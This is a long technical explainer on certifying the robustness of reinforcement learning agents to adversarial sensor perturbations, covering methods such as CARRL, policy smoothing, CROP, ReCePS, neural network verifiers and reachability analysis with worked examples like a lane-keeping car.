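Lütjens and colleagues tested CARRL in a simulation where an agent moving at 1 m/s must reach a goal without hitting a second moving agent, which represents a pedestrian. At each step, the agent picks one of 11 changes of heading, up to 30 degrees either way. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.25 for a collision. The disturbances changed only the pedestrian's observed position. In one run with errors of up to 40 cm, the ordinary network collided, while CARRL with ε = 0.1 avoided the pedestrian and reached the goal.

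Across 500 episodes per setting, larger values of CARRL's ε reduced collisions under both random noise and a gradient attack. Reward increased up to an ε of about 0.1, but in Everett and colleagues' tests it dropped sharply above about 0.2. At ε = 2 the agent ran away from the obstacle and never reached its goal. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that such large ranges include states far from the training data, where the learned Q-values are wrong. They add that even with perfect Q-values, the agent might flee or stop if every action could lead to a collision.

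CARRL also worked in CartPole, where an attack with a budget of 0.075 reduced the ordinary agent's score from 200 to 105. With ε = 0.1, CARRL restored the score to 200. But these attacks were computed one step at a time, as if the agent followed its ordinary network, so they don't measure CARRL's worst case. An attacker who knew about CARRL might do more harm.

Everett and colleagues compared CARRL with a slower method that computes tighter bounds by solving a linear program. The two chose the same action more than 99% of the time when the budget ε was below 0.1. In the pedestrian task, computing CARRL's bounds raised the time per decision from 0.30 to 1.85 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, which is fast enough for real-time use with a network of this size.

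### Why a guaranteed value is not a guaranteed return

The braking car example shows what CARRL's lower bounds do and don't guarantee. The adversary can swap the readings, so the car could be at Far or Near whatever the sensor reads.

| True state | Q-value of Go | Q-value of Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 10 | 9 |
| Near | −100 | 10 |
| Lower of the two | −100 | 9 |

CARRL picks Brake at every step. The car never crashes, but it never leaves Far either, so its return is 0 despite a guaranteed value of 9. That Q-value assumes that the car brakes only once and then drives normally with correct readings.

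Everett and colleagues also give a certificate for each decision. The chosen action is worse than the best action for the true state by at most

(highest upper bound on any action's Q-value) − (lower bound for the chosen action).

For the car, this is 10 − 9 = 1. But a loss of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which is what the parked car loses from its nominal return of 10. With γ = 0.99, the same loss per step could add up to 100, so a small loss per decision can still allow a large loss over an episode.

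The certificate also depends on the learned Q-values being correct. Everett and colleagues assume that training has found the optimal Q-function, but acknowledge that real training only approximates it. If every Q-value is within α of the correct one, the bound on the loss from each decision grows by 2α. In practice the evaluator rarely knows α, and the errors are likely to be largest in unusual situations, where the guarantee matters most.

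### From possible actions to total reward

Oikarinen and colleagues use bounds to estimate the reward of a whole episode. At each state, they compute a range for every action's score and count an action as possible if the top of its range is at least as high as the bottom of every other action's range. An action that fails this test scores lower than some other action under every admissible disturbance, so no such disturbance can make the agent choose it.

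Absolute worst-case reward (AWC) follows every sequence of possible actions and takes the lowest total reward. This is a true lower bound on the worst-case return if the policy and environment are both deterministic. For the braking car, AWC finds the −89 collision after two steps. But there can be too many sequences to follow. An episode with two possible actions at each of 80 steps has about 10²⁴ sequences.

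Greedy worst-case reward (GWC) follows only one sequence:

1. Start with a total of 0.
2. At the current state, compute the agent's undisturbed score for each action and the range that disturbances could produce.
3. List the possible actions.
4. Take the possible action with the lowest undisturbed score.
5. Add the reward to the total, move to the next state and repeat from step 2 until the episode ends.

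GWC needs one set of bounds per time step, so its computation time grows linearly with episode length. But in the braking car example, it keeps the car at Far and returns 0 instead of −89, so its result is an estimate, not a lower bound.

GWC can also be too low. In the small network with readings of (1, 0), the braking score ranges from 1.1 to 1.5 and the going score from 0.8 to 1.2. These ranges are exact, but they overlap, so GWC would count Go as possible and take it, even though the margin calculation proved that no admissible disturbance can make this car go. Bounding the difference between two scores directly, as linear relaxation did, is more accurate than comparing their separate ranges.

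In Oikarinen and colleagues' test on Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, GWC usually matched the slower AWC calculation, while ACR tracked it less closely. The GWC result is encouraging but narrow evidence, because the researchers ran a RADIAL agent for only 80 steps and looked only at whether it earned its first point. Freeway is also probably an easy case for a greedy method, because holding the chicken back is harmful both immediately and later, whereas the braking car has to do well at first in order to crash.

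### A score of 44,300 or 0

The results from GWC and an ordinary attack differed most strikingly on the Atari game RoadRunner. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), took 10 small gradient steps on every frame to change the agent's action. SA-DQN is Zhang and colleagues' deep Q-network, trained with a penalty for changing its action under small disturbances. The table gives average scores over 20 episodes, with GWC and ACR calculated at a budget of 1/255.

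| Agent | No attack | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 5/255 | GWC | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 0 | 60.2% |
| RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 | 45,770 | 99.4% |

Judged by PGD at 1/255, SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN are equally robust. Under GWC, SA-DQN doesn't score a single point.

One possible explanation is that PGD is a weak attack. It is designed to change the agent's action, regardless of whether the new action is worse or how it affects later steps. Oikarinen and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes scored higher under PGD than without it, and took this as a sign that the attack is weak. A better attack at 1/255 might bring SA-DQN's score close to 0.

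Loose bounds could also explain the result. At about 40% of steps, the bounds could not rule out a change of action, but this doesn't mean that a disturbance could cause one, so GWC may have followed a sequence of actions that no adversary can produce. The comparison may also favor RADIAL, because its agents train on interval bounds and so probably have tighter ones.

An attacker may not be able to produce the GWC run that scored zero, so these results show only that SA-DQN's worst-case score is between 0, the lowest possible score in RoadRunner, and about 44,300. An evaluator could narrow this range by searching at each step for an admissible image that causes the action GWC chose. If the search succeeded at every step, the GWC run would become a real attack, and its score would be a valid upper bound. If it failed at some step, a tighter verifier might prove that the action is impossible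 there.

RADIAL-DQN's GWC score is higher than its score with no attack, which would make no sense for a true worst case. The difference is within the sampling error for 20 episodes, but it is another reason not to report GWC as a lower bound.

### What the word "certified" covers

Researchers use "certified" for several guarantees, including two that do not guarantee a minimum return. Everett and colleagues use it to mean that each decision comes with a limit on how far it falls short of the best one. For image classifiers, certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly under every allowed disturbance.

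Oikarinen and colleagues object to the term "certified defense" because training gives no certificates for unseen data. The same objection applies to evaluation results. A bound computed at one state covers only the disturbances around that state, so an ACR of 100% over 1,000 test drives doesn't cover a drive that begins with the car slightly closer to the edge of the lane. CARRL avoids this problem by computing new bounds for each observation, but it still depends on its learned Q-values.

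An evaluator can cover unseen states by proving a property for a whole region at once. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must never move forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. The evaluator describes this situation as a range for each sensor reading and uses a verifier to prove that "forward" never has the highest score. Larger regions make the bounds looser, so the verifier has to divide these regions into smaller pieces, and in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially.

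### How far verifiers scale in 2026

Verifiers now handle networks far larger than most of the policies discussed so far, at least for questions about a single decision. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest annual contest between these tools, in which the test networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was VGG16, an image classifier with 150,528 input values, for which the organizers allowed an average of 20 minutes per question. Verifiers now attempt questions about networks of this size, but they cannot necessarily answer all of them.

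CARRL's pedestrian network has two hidden layers of 64 units, and the Atari networks that Oikarinen and colleagues tested have about 3.3 million parameters. Several competition benchmarks use image classifiers about as large as those Atari networks, and another uses traffic-sign recognition networks with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. It adjusts the slopes of the bounding lines to make the bounds as tight as possible, then splits undecided units into cases if the proof still fails. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, came ninth of 13. It first runs PGD to look for a disturbance that breaks the property, then tries to prove the property with CROWN. An evaluator could also run the attack first, since a successful attack rules out a proof.

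A bug in a verifier could produce a false certificate, so the competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one. Rounding is a subtler problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round the numbers when they run a network. Ladner and colleagues note that borderline results can depend on how the software runs the network. An evaluator should be wary of a certificate with a tiny margin, such as 0.00001, and could repeat important proofs with a second tool.

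Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on small networks for reinforcement learning tasks such as CartPole, a simulated moon landing and aircraft collision avoidance. Bound propagation consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of verification queries grew. Some tools also map where in the state space a policy chooses unsafe actions, which helps developers decide what to retrain. On one small collision-avoidance task, computing an exact map took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method found 91% of the unsafe region in 13 seconds.

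Newer kinds of policy are harder to verify. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, use operations that straight lines approximate poorly. The competition's benchmark for image-classifying transformers uses networks with only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Agents with memory are difficult for a different reason, which is that their actions depend on an internal state as well as the current observation. A verifier can allow for every internal state within some range, but many of these states could never arise from a real history, so the resulting bounds may be too loose to use. An agent like DreamerV3 would be hard to verify because of both its memory and its size.

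The lane-keeping agent is a much easier case if its policy is a small network without memory, because its only inputs are a few measurements. It chooses a steering angle rather than an action from a list, so GWC and CARRL don't apply directly, and ACR would be close to 0 because almost any disturbance changes the angle slightly. Bound propagation gives a range of angles. Suppose the allowed measurement errors in some state could make the agent command anything from −0.8° to 0.3°. Adding the specification's steering error of 0.2° gives a range of −1.0° to 0.5° for the wheels. Whether the car stays in its lane then depends on how it moves over the following steps, which can't be worked out from the network's weights alone.

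## Certifying the reward of a whole episode by adding noise

Randomized smoothing lets an evaluator prove a lower bound on the return without analyzing the network's weights or the car's motion. Researchers first used this technique to certify image classifiers. It adds random noise to a system's input, measures how often the system still succeeds, and calculates how far a disturbance could lower that success rate. Kumar and colleagues extended it to whole episodes and called it policy smoothing. At every step, the agent adds fresh Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to each number in its observation, then acts on the noisy observation.

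The noise protects the agent by masking small disturbances. If noise already moves a position reading by about 20 cm, an adversary that shifts it by another 2 cm barely changes the distribution of readings the agent receives. If the agent earns a high reward despite the noise, the adversary can therefore reduce that reward by only a limited amount.

### The guarantee and how it weakens with time

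Suppose an episode counts as a success if its return reaches some threshold, and let p be the probability of success with the noise but no adversary. The adversary has an l2 budget ε for the whole episode, so the squares of all its changes, added over every number and every step, come to at most ε². Under any such adversary, the probability of success is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33. If ε equals σ, we subtract 1 to get 1.33, and Φ(1.33) is about 0.91. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time with noise alone will therefore succeed at least about 91% of the time under attack.

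An adversary that can change each observation by at most b has a total budget of at most b√T over T steps. The table uses b = 0.02, σ = 0.2 and p = 0.99.

| Steps | Total budget ε | ε/σ | Guaranteed probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 3.16 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 10.00 | Almost 0 |

The guarantee becomes very weak in long episodes, even though the disturbance at each step is only a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. A shift of 0.02 is hard to detect in a single reading, but the average of 1,000 readings has a standard deviation of only 0.2/√1000 ≈ 0.006, so a constant shift of 0.02 moves the average by more than three standard deviations. If an agent's success depended on that average, the shift could make it fail most of the time. The guarantee has to cover such an agent because the formula applies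 to any agent, regardless of how it works.

### Where the formula comes from

The proof is easiest for an agent that reads one number and acts once. Noise spreads the reading in a bell curve around the true value, and a disturbance of ε shifts the curve without changing its shape. The evaluator knows that the readings on which the agent succeeds have probability p under the original curve, but not which readings they are. The evaluator must therefore find the lowest probability those readings could have under the shifted curve.

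By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, the worst case is an agent that succeeds on exactly the readings that the shift makes relatively least likely. If the curve moves to the right, these are the readings on the left, so the agent succeeds below some cutoff and fails above it. For the agent to succeed with probability p before the shift, the cutoff must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) above the true value. After the shift, it lies σΦ⁻¹(p) − ε above the new center, and dividing by σ gives the formula.

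The same argument works for long lists of numbers because Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so only the length of the shift matters. If the adversary had to choose all its disturbances before the episode began, the evaluator could treat the whole episode as one long observation, and the proof would be complete.

But a real adversary can react during the episode. Suppose the agent steers left after the first reading, and the adversary infers that noise pushed that reading to the right. The adversary may then disturb the second reading, which it would otherwise have left alone. On a plot of both readings, this attack moves one half of the bell-shaped cloud and leaves the other half in place. The ordinary proof fails because it requires the cloud to keep its shape.

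Kumar and colleagues repair it with an adaptive version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma:

1. They replace an adversary that makes random choices with one that doesn't. For any random adversary, some fixed way of making those choices does at least as much harm.
2. They let the adversary use up its remaining budget at the last step, which can only lower the worst-case probability.
3. They work backward from the end. Given everything that has happened up to some step, the disturbances at that step and the next are fixed shifts with a known combined length. Since only the length matters, the proof can replace them with one shift of the same length at the earlier step.

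Repeating the third step moves the whole budget into the first number of the first observation, which is the one-number case again. So no combination of agent, environment and reacting adversary can produce a lower probability than the one-number case, although the strongest attack on a particular agent need not come at the start. Kumar and colleagues describe a one-step game in which the success rate falls exactly to the bound, so a better formula would need more information about the agent or the environment.

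The theorem requires the adversary to choose each disturbance before the agent draws that step's noise, because an attacker who could predict the random number generator's output could cancel the noise. The other assumptions are weak. Kumar and colleagues note in the published version of their paper that the agent may see only part of the state and that the process need not be Markov. Policy smoothing can therefore work for large networks and agents with memory, which are hard to certify with bound propagation, as long as they still perform well with the noise.

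### From success rates to returns

Applying the bound at every threshold gives a lower bound on the expected return. Suppose that, with noise alone, a lane-keeping agent earns 1,000 points on 90% of drives, 500 on 9% and nothing on 1%, for an average of 945. If ε = σ, the probability of earning at least 500 falls from 0.99 to no less than 0.91, and the probability of earning 1,000 from 0.90 to no less than 0.61. The expected return is therefore at least 500 × 0.91 + 500 × 0.61, or about 760.

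The evaluator doesn't know these probabilities exactly and has to use lower confidence limits from a sample of noisy episodes. Even if no episode fails, the sample size limits the guarantee. The table uses 95% confidence.

| Episodes, all successful | Lower limit for p | Guarantee if ε = σ | Guarantee if ε = 3.16σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.970 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.9970 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.99970 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
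| 100,000 | 0.99997 | 0.999 | 0.80 |

Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each certificate. At their reported speeds, this takes about half an hour for CartPole and almost four hours for Freeway on one graphics processor. They trained their agents with noise because an agent that has never seen noise may perform badly with it. When an agent looks at several recent frames, each frame keeps the noise and disturbance it received when it first appeared.

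Policy smoothing gave useful lower bounds on reward for a single round of Pong, which lasts about 100 steps, but not for a full game to 21 points. The formula allows for the possibility that a disturbance affects every later reward, whereas in Pong a lost round has little effect on the next one. To spoil every round of a longer game, an attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the agent can't tolerate any more noise than before.

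### CROP's three certificates

Wu and colleagues' framework, CROP, gives the adversary an l2 budget at each step. Its simplest certificate covers one action at a time. The agent averages each action's Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. Let q₁ and q₂ be the two highest averages, on a scale where the lowest possible Q-value is 0 and the highest is 1. No disturbance smaller than

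r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

can change the action. With σ = 0.2, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.6, this certified radius is 0.059. Allowing for sampling error with 10,000 noisy copies lowers it to 0.051.

In Pong, the certified radius was small while the ball moved toward the opponent and grew quickly as the ball came back toward the agent's paddle. The actions an adversary could most easily change were therefore often the ones that mattered least. This is another reason to certify the return directly instead of counting certified actions.

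CROP's global smoothing certifies the reward of a whole episode by adding noise throughout it, as policy smoothing does. One version gives a very loose lower bound on the average return. For an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, when the attacker's total budget equals the noise's standard deviation σ, it guarantees a success rate of only 19%, compared with 91% from Kumar and colleagues' formula. Wu and colleagues, who developed CROP, consider the bound too loose for practical use.

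The other version gives a lower bound on a percentile of the return, such as the median. It uses the same formula as policy smoothing, with a total budget of b√T. In the 1,000-step example, the certified lower bound on the median is the fourth-worst return among 10,000 noisy episodes. With that many episodes, the method can't certify the median once the total budget exceeds about 3.4σ.

Wu and colleagues say that global smoothing doesn't cover an adversary that reacts to events. Kumar and colleagues' lemma appears to remove this limitation for the percentile version, since the same formula holds there for adversaries that react.

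CROP's third certificate comes from a tree search that follows every sequence of actions the adversary might cause and takes the lowest total reward as the lower bound. Oikarinen and colleagues' AWC calculation does the same, but CROP uses certified radii to list the possible actions. To save time, the search drops a sequence once its reward reaches the lowest total found so far. This shortcut is valid only if rewards are never negative, so Wu and colleagues gave a lost ball a reward of zero.

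More noise doesn't always raise the certified return, because it also brings the Q-values of different actions closer together. For a RADIAL agent on Freeway with a per-step budget of 1.2 (enough to change one number in the image from 0 to 1, but not two), the search certified a return of 2 with σ = 0.75 but only 1 with σ = 1.

Like AWC, the search needs a deterministic environment and can take exponential time. Some runs took four to five days, and each run certifies only the starting state it was given. Wu and colleagues searched 200 steps ahead in the Atari games but only 10 in CartPole and in Highway, a simulated driving task with five actions, such as changing lanes and slowing down.

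Wu and colleagues allow a 5% chance of error at each state and put the confidence in the whole result at 0.95ᴺ, where N is the number of states the adversary could attack. They expect N to be small, but this confidence is below 50% for 14 states and below 1% for 100. An evaluator can get 95% confidence over 1,000 states by allowing only about a 0.005% chance of error at each one, which makes the margin for sampling error about 1.8 times as wide.

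### Other norms and risk-averse goals

An adversary changes how likely each possible episode is. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, bound this change with a divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They calculate the largest divergence a given budget allows, then find the lowest expected return over all distributions within that limit. This is a convex optimization problem with two unknowns, and solving it took 0.016 seconds per budget for CartPole. They solve it using 1,000 noisy episodes, then calculate the lower bound on expected return from 10,000 new ones.

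The calculation also needs the lowest return any episode could produce. An evaluator should take this from the rules of the task, because the lowest return in a sample may be higher than the true minimum, which would make the floor invalid.

ReCePS covers l1 budgets, which limit the sum of the absolute changes, as well as l2 budgets. It can also certify an agent against an adversary that changes a limited number of the agent's actions. For this, the agent randomizes its actions instead of its observations by deliberately taking a bad action with some probability.

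For l1 budgets, policy smoothing's older formula gives a better guarantee than ReCePS. ReCePS measures divergence by total variation, the most an attack can change the probability of any event. Li and colleagues prove that this is at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, which is 0.38 for ε = σ, so an agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a floor of 0.61 on its success rate under attack. Policy smoothing's l2 floor of 0.91 also holds, because the l2 size of a disturbance is never larger than its l1 size.

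Mu and colleagues report higher floors than policy smoothing for l2 budgets, especially on Freeway with large budgets, though the advantage shrank as σ increased. Any such advantage must come from how the methods handle thresholds or sampling error, because no valid method that knows only the distribution of returns can guarantee more than the policy-smoothing bound. A version of Kumar and colleagues' one-step game with many levels of return instead of two shows this, since one attack lowers the probability of reaching each level exactly to the bound.

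Li and colleagues' certificates, from September 2026, extend ReCePS to evaluators who want to penalize variable returns. They replace the expected return with the exponential utility

(1/β) × ln(E[exp(β × return)]),

where E is the average over episodes and β is negative. Suppose an agent earns 1 point in 90% of episodes and nothing in the rest. Its average is 0.9, but its utility with β = −0.6 is 0.87. If every reward were 10 times as large, the utility would be 3.8 out of 10, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Li and colleagues rescale rewards in all their tasks, partly because the exponentials of large returns become too small to compute.

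The experiments used a simulated moon landing, CartPole and a machine replacement problem. Agents trained with a risk-averse goal generally had higher certified floors, even when the certificate covered the ordinary average reward. On the moon landing, floors rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. In the machine replacement problem, a risk-averse agent repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly wrong reading is less likely to change its decision, but an agent that is too cautious pays for repairs it doesn't need. A similar trade-off may explain the rise and fall on the moon landing.

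The large budgets in these experiments call for caution because they run up to 1, which is 20 times the noise on the moon landing. Under Kumar and colleagues' formula, even 10,000 noisy episodes without a failure can't guarantee a 5% chance of success once the budget exceeds about 5σ.

Mu et al. and Li et al. both simplify their analysis by assuming the adversary disturbs only the first step. Taken literally, this assumption would exclude nearly every attack that matters. For l1 and l2 budgets on observations, a lemma by Kumar et al. justifies it by proving that adaptive disturbances at later steps can't produce a worse bound.

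The same lemma bounds the whole distribution of returns, so it also gives lower bounds on other risk measures. In the lane-keeping example with returns of 0, 500 and 1,000, the CVaR over the worst 10% of drives is 450 with noise alone. Under attack with ε = σ, the guaranteed value falls to about 38, because failures could rise from 1% to 9.2% of drives.

The table compares how the researchers tested each method.

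| Method | Adversary | Tasks, with steps per episode where stated | Evidence | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy smoothing | l2 budget per episode; may react | One-round Pong (about 100), CartPole (200), Freeway (250), Mountain Car (999) | 10,000 episodes; 95% confidence | Weak for long episodes |
| CROP, global smoothing | l2 budget per step; fixed in advance | Pong and Freeway (500), CartPole (200), Highway (30) | 10,000 episodes; 95% confidence | Proof doesn't cover reactions |
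| CROP, tree search | l2 budget per step; may react | Pong and Freeway (200), CartPole and Highway (10) | 10,000 noise samples per state; 95% confidence at each | Deterministic environment, one starting state |
| ReCePS | l1 or l2 budget per episode, or a number of changed actions | CartPole, Freeway, Mountain Car | 11,000 episodes; 99% confidence | Analysis puts the disturbance at the first step |
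| Risk-averse certificates | l1 or l2 budget per episode | Moon landing, CartPole, machine replacement | Sampled episodes; 99% confidence | Analysis puts the disturbance at the first step |

### How the floors compare with attacks

Kumar and colleagues built an attack with a limited perturbation budget for the whole episode. To save budget, it disturbs an observation only if doing so would lower the Q-value of the agent's action by more than a set amount. In one-round Pong and CartPole, this attack reduced the reward of ordinary agents below the lower bounds certified for the smoothed agents. The smoothed agents were therefore guaranteed, at the certificate's confidence level, to do better against any adversary within the budget than the ordinary agents did against this attack.

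The attack did much less harm to the smoothed agents than the certificates allowed. Kumar and colleagues say a loose certificate or a weak attack could explain the difference. Smoothed agents are hard to attack because the adversary can target only the average effect of the noise, while the agent acts on a single random draw. The attack also relies on Q-values, so it has the same weakness as MinQ.

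CROP's tree search left a much smaller gap between the certified floor and the return under attack. Over a wide range of budgets, a gradient attack from the same starting state reduced the return to the certified floor, so the floor is the worst-case return for that agent, starting state and number of steps. But on Highway, a clear gap remained for the RADIAL and CARRL agents when σ was large. Mu and colleagues also plot attack results beside their floors, but Li and colleagues report no attacks.

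### What the certificate costs

The certificate covers the agent only when it runs with noise. If a manufacturer tests a car with noise and then removes the noise to make the steering smoother, the guarantee no longer applies. CROP's tree search certifies an agent that averages over many noisy copies of its observation at every decision. Processing 10,000 copies took 2 to 9 seconds for the Atari networks, but the lane-keeping agent has only a tenth of a second per decision. Its network would be much smaller, but it might still have to use fewer copies, which would make the certificate looser.

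The success rate p has to come from a simulator, since 10,000 real drives of 100 seconds would take more than 11 days of nonstop driving and some might crash. Small errors in the simulator can greatly change the guarantee. If the agent succeeds on 99% of simulated drives but only 95% of real ones, the simulated rate gives a guarantee of 0.91 for ε = σ, while the true guarantee is 0.74.

Adding noise cannot certify the lane-keeping agent to its specification. The specification allows an error of 10 cm in lane position at every step, which gives an l2 budget of 3.16 m over 1,000 steps. Even a guarantee of 0.91 would require noise with a standard deviation of 3.16 m, close to the width of a lane. The agent would have to stay in its lane on 99% of drives despite that noise. Errors in heading and speed would add to the budget, and no finite budget covers the seven faulty readings that may take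 any value.

Much of this weakness comes from ignoring how a car moves. A steering error of a fraction of a degree shifts the car only slightly in a tenth of a second, and the agent can correct it at the next step. Policy smoothing doesn't account for such corrections, because its formula must also hold for environments in which one small error ruins the rest of the episode.

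## Verifying the agent together with its environment

A proof can take a car's ability to correct small errors into account only if it includes a model of how the car moves.

### Why checking each step is not enough

Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every time step and still become unsafe as errors build up. Suppose an evaluator proves that sensor errors can turn a car at most 0.1° from its intended heading. At 30 m/s, with 10 decisions per second, a 0.1° error moves the car about half a centimeter sideways per step. A policy that steers back toward the middle of the lane keeps the car close to it, but with a policy that doesn't correct for lane position, the same error can move the car 5.2 m over 1,000 steps, more than the width of a lane. The 0.1° bound holds for both policies, so the evaluator can't use it to tell which one is safe.

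A crash can also become unavoidable well before it happens. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) calls the set of states from which failure is unavoidable the losing set, and gives the example of a car traveling too fast to stop before an obstacle. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. If it starts braking only 30 m from the obstacle, it hits the obstacle two seconds later at 10 m/s, even if it reads every sensor correctly and brakes as hard as it can at every step. A test that looks only one step ahead would not detect the problem until just before the crash.

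### Following a set of states through time

Reachability analysis works out where the agent could go from all of its possible starting states at once. With sensor errors included, it goes as follows:

1. Start with a box (a range for each number in the state) that contains every state in which the drive could begin.
2. Widen the box by the allowed sensor errors, so that it contains everything the agent might observe.
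3. Use bound propagation to find the range of actions the policy could take on those observations.
4. Put the ranges of states and actions through the equations of motion, and enclose all the possible next states in a new box.
5. Check whether the new box, or any state the car could pass through on the way to it, overlaps the unsafe set. If not, repeat from step 2 with the new box.

If T rounds pass without an overlap, no admissible adversary can cause a failure within T steps. If a new box lies inside the previous one, all later boxes will too, and the agent is safe forever. An overlap doesn't prove that the agent is unsafe, because each box may contain states that the car can't reach. Some of this over-approximation is unavoidable. Kresse and colleagues note that the exact problem is undecidable for sufficiently general systems, so no algorithm can solve every case.

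### How the boxes grow

Consider a car that creeps up to a stop line 2 m in front of a wall. Let x be its distance from the line in meters, so that the wall is at x = −2. At each step, the policy moves the car forward by a fifth of the distance its sensor reads, or backward if the reading is negative. The sensor error e is at most 0.5 m in either direction, so

next x = x − 0.2(x + e).

The car starts between 9 and 11 m from the line. Its first reading is therefore between 8.5 and 11.5 m, and the car moves between 1.7 and 2.3 m. The simplest interval method subtracts the largest movement from the smallest distance, which gives 9 − 2.3 = 6.7 m. But the car can move 2.3 m only if it starts 11 m away, so it cannot end up 6.7 m from the line. The table shows how this mistake builds up.

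| Step | Computed range of x | True range of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 11 | 9 to 11 |
| 1 | 6.7 to 9.3 | 7.1 to 8.9 |
| 2 | 4.7 to 8.1 | 5.6 to 7.2 |
| 4 | 1.5 to 6.7 | 3.4 to 4.8 |
| 6 | −1.4 to 6.6 | 2.0 to 3.3 |
| 7 | −2.8 to 7.0 | 1.5 to 2.7 |

The true range shrinks because cars that are farther away move farther. The computed range widens by a fifth of its width plus 0.2 m at every step. By step 7 it includes the wall, so the method can no longer rule out a collision, and after 50 steps it is about 27 km wide.

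Simplifying the formula before bounding it solves the problem here. The next position becomes 0.8x − 0.2e, which contains x only once, so the computed range equals the true one. Linear relaxation does this automatically, but a real policy is only roughly linear, so some error remains and builds up. An evaluator can reduce this error by cutting the box into smaller pieces, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the size of the state. Dividing the range of each state variable into 10 slices makes 10 pieces for this car and 10 billion for a system with 10 state variables.

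### Proofs without a time limit

An evaluator can find a set of states that the car can never leave, instead of following the car step by step. For the stop-line car, the positions from −0.5 to 11 form such a set. From anywhere in this set, the next position is at least 0.8 × (−0.5) − 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.5 and at most 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 8.9. The car starts inside the set, so it stays there and never comes within 1.5 m of the wall.

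A barrier function, h, describes such a set. It is zero at the edge that the system must not cross and positive on the safe side. In discrete time, the proof must show that

h(next x) ≥ (1 − α) × h(x)

for some α between 0 and 1, whatever the adversary does. Then h can shrink toward zero but never become negative. For the car, h(x) = x + 0.5 works with α = 0.2.

A Lyapunov function, V, measures how far the system is from its target. With disturbances, the proof must show that

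V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ) × V(x) + ν,

where κ is the fraction by which V shrinks at each step and ν is the most a disturbance can add. The system then settles to a level of V no higher than ν/κ. For the car, V(x) = |x| works with κ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, so it ends up within 0.5 m of the line. This proof alone doesn't rule out a collision on the way, because |x| treats both sides of the line alike. The barrier function rules out the collision but would also work for a car that never moved.

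Suitable functions are hard to find for a neural policy, so researchers often train a second neural network to serve as h or V. They must then prove that this network meets the condition at every relevant state. Li, Zhong and colleagues explain how to do this with α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification competition, in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). They combine the policy, the equations of motion and the certificate into one function, which lets the verifier keep track of quantities that appear more than once. A disturbance, such as a sensor error, can be an extra input to this function.

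The verifier accepts only boxes as input, while a Lyapunov condition usually has to hold only where V is below some level ρ. This region is rarely a box, and requiring the condition throughout the surrounding box may fail even when the certificate is valid. Li, Zhong and colleagues therefore check that every x in the box meets at least one of two conditions:

- V(x) is at least ρ, so x lies outside the region that matters.
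- V falls by the required amount, and the next state is still in the box.

α,β-CROWN first uses gradients to search for a state that meets neither condition, then tries to prove that none exists. In control problems, its branch and bound usually splits the box itself instead of the network's units, along the direction that seems to affect the bound most. It can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. If time runs out, the result is "unknown".

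Training can also use the verifier's bounds directly. Li, Zhong and colleagues report that this produced a controller for a simulated two-dimensional drone that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

### Three results from 2026

Kresse and colleagues repaired five controllers for adaptive cruise control, in which a car must not hit the car ahead, which drives at constant speed. Their method, ReachECO, runs reachability analysis until it finds a possible collision, then looks for a safer action at that step. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for an action that leads to safety over two steps, and so on. The controllers divide the state space into cells and take a single action in each, so ReachECO can change the action in one cell without affecting the others. All five repaired controllers passed verification, and their mean reward rose from 2,434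 to 3,861.

Knowing which states are already lost makes verification and repair much faster. On a smaller version of the task, ReachECO took 163 seconds when only collisions were marked unsafe, 29 seconds when it also recorded losing states as it found them, and 3 seconds when it had the exact losing set from the start.

In a separate task, a controller for a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 runs, but reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the possible violation was a rare failure that the runs missed or a result of over-approximation.

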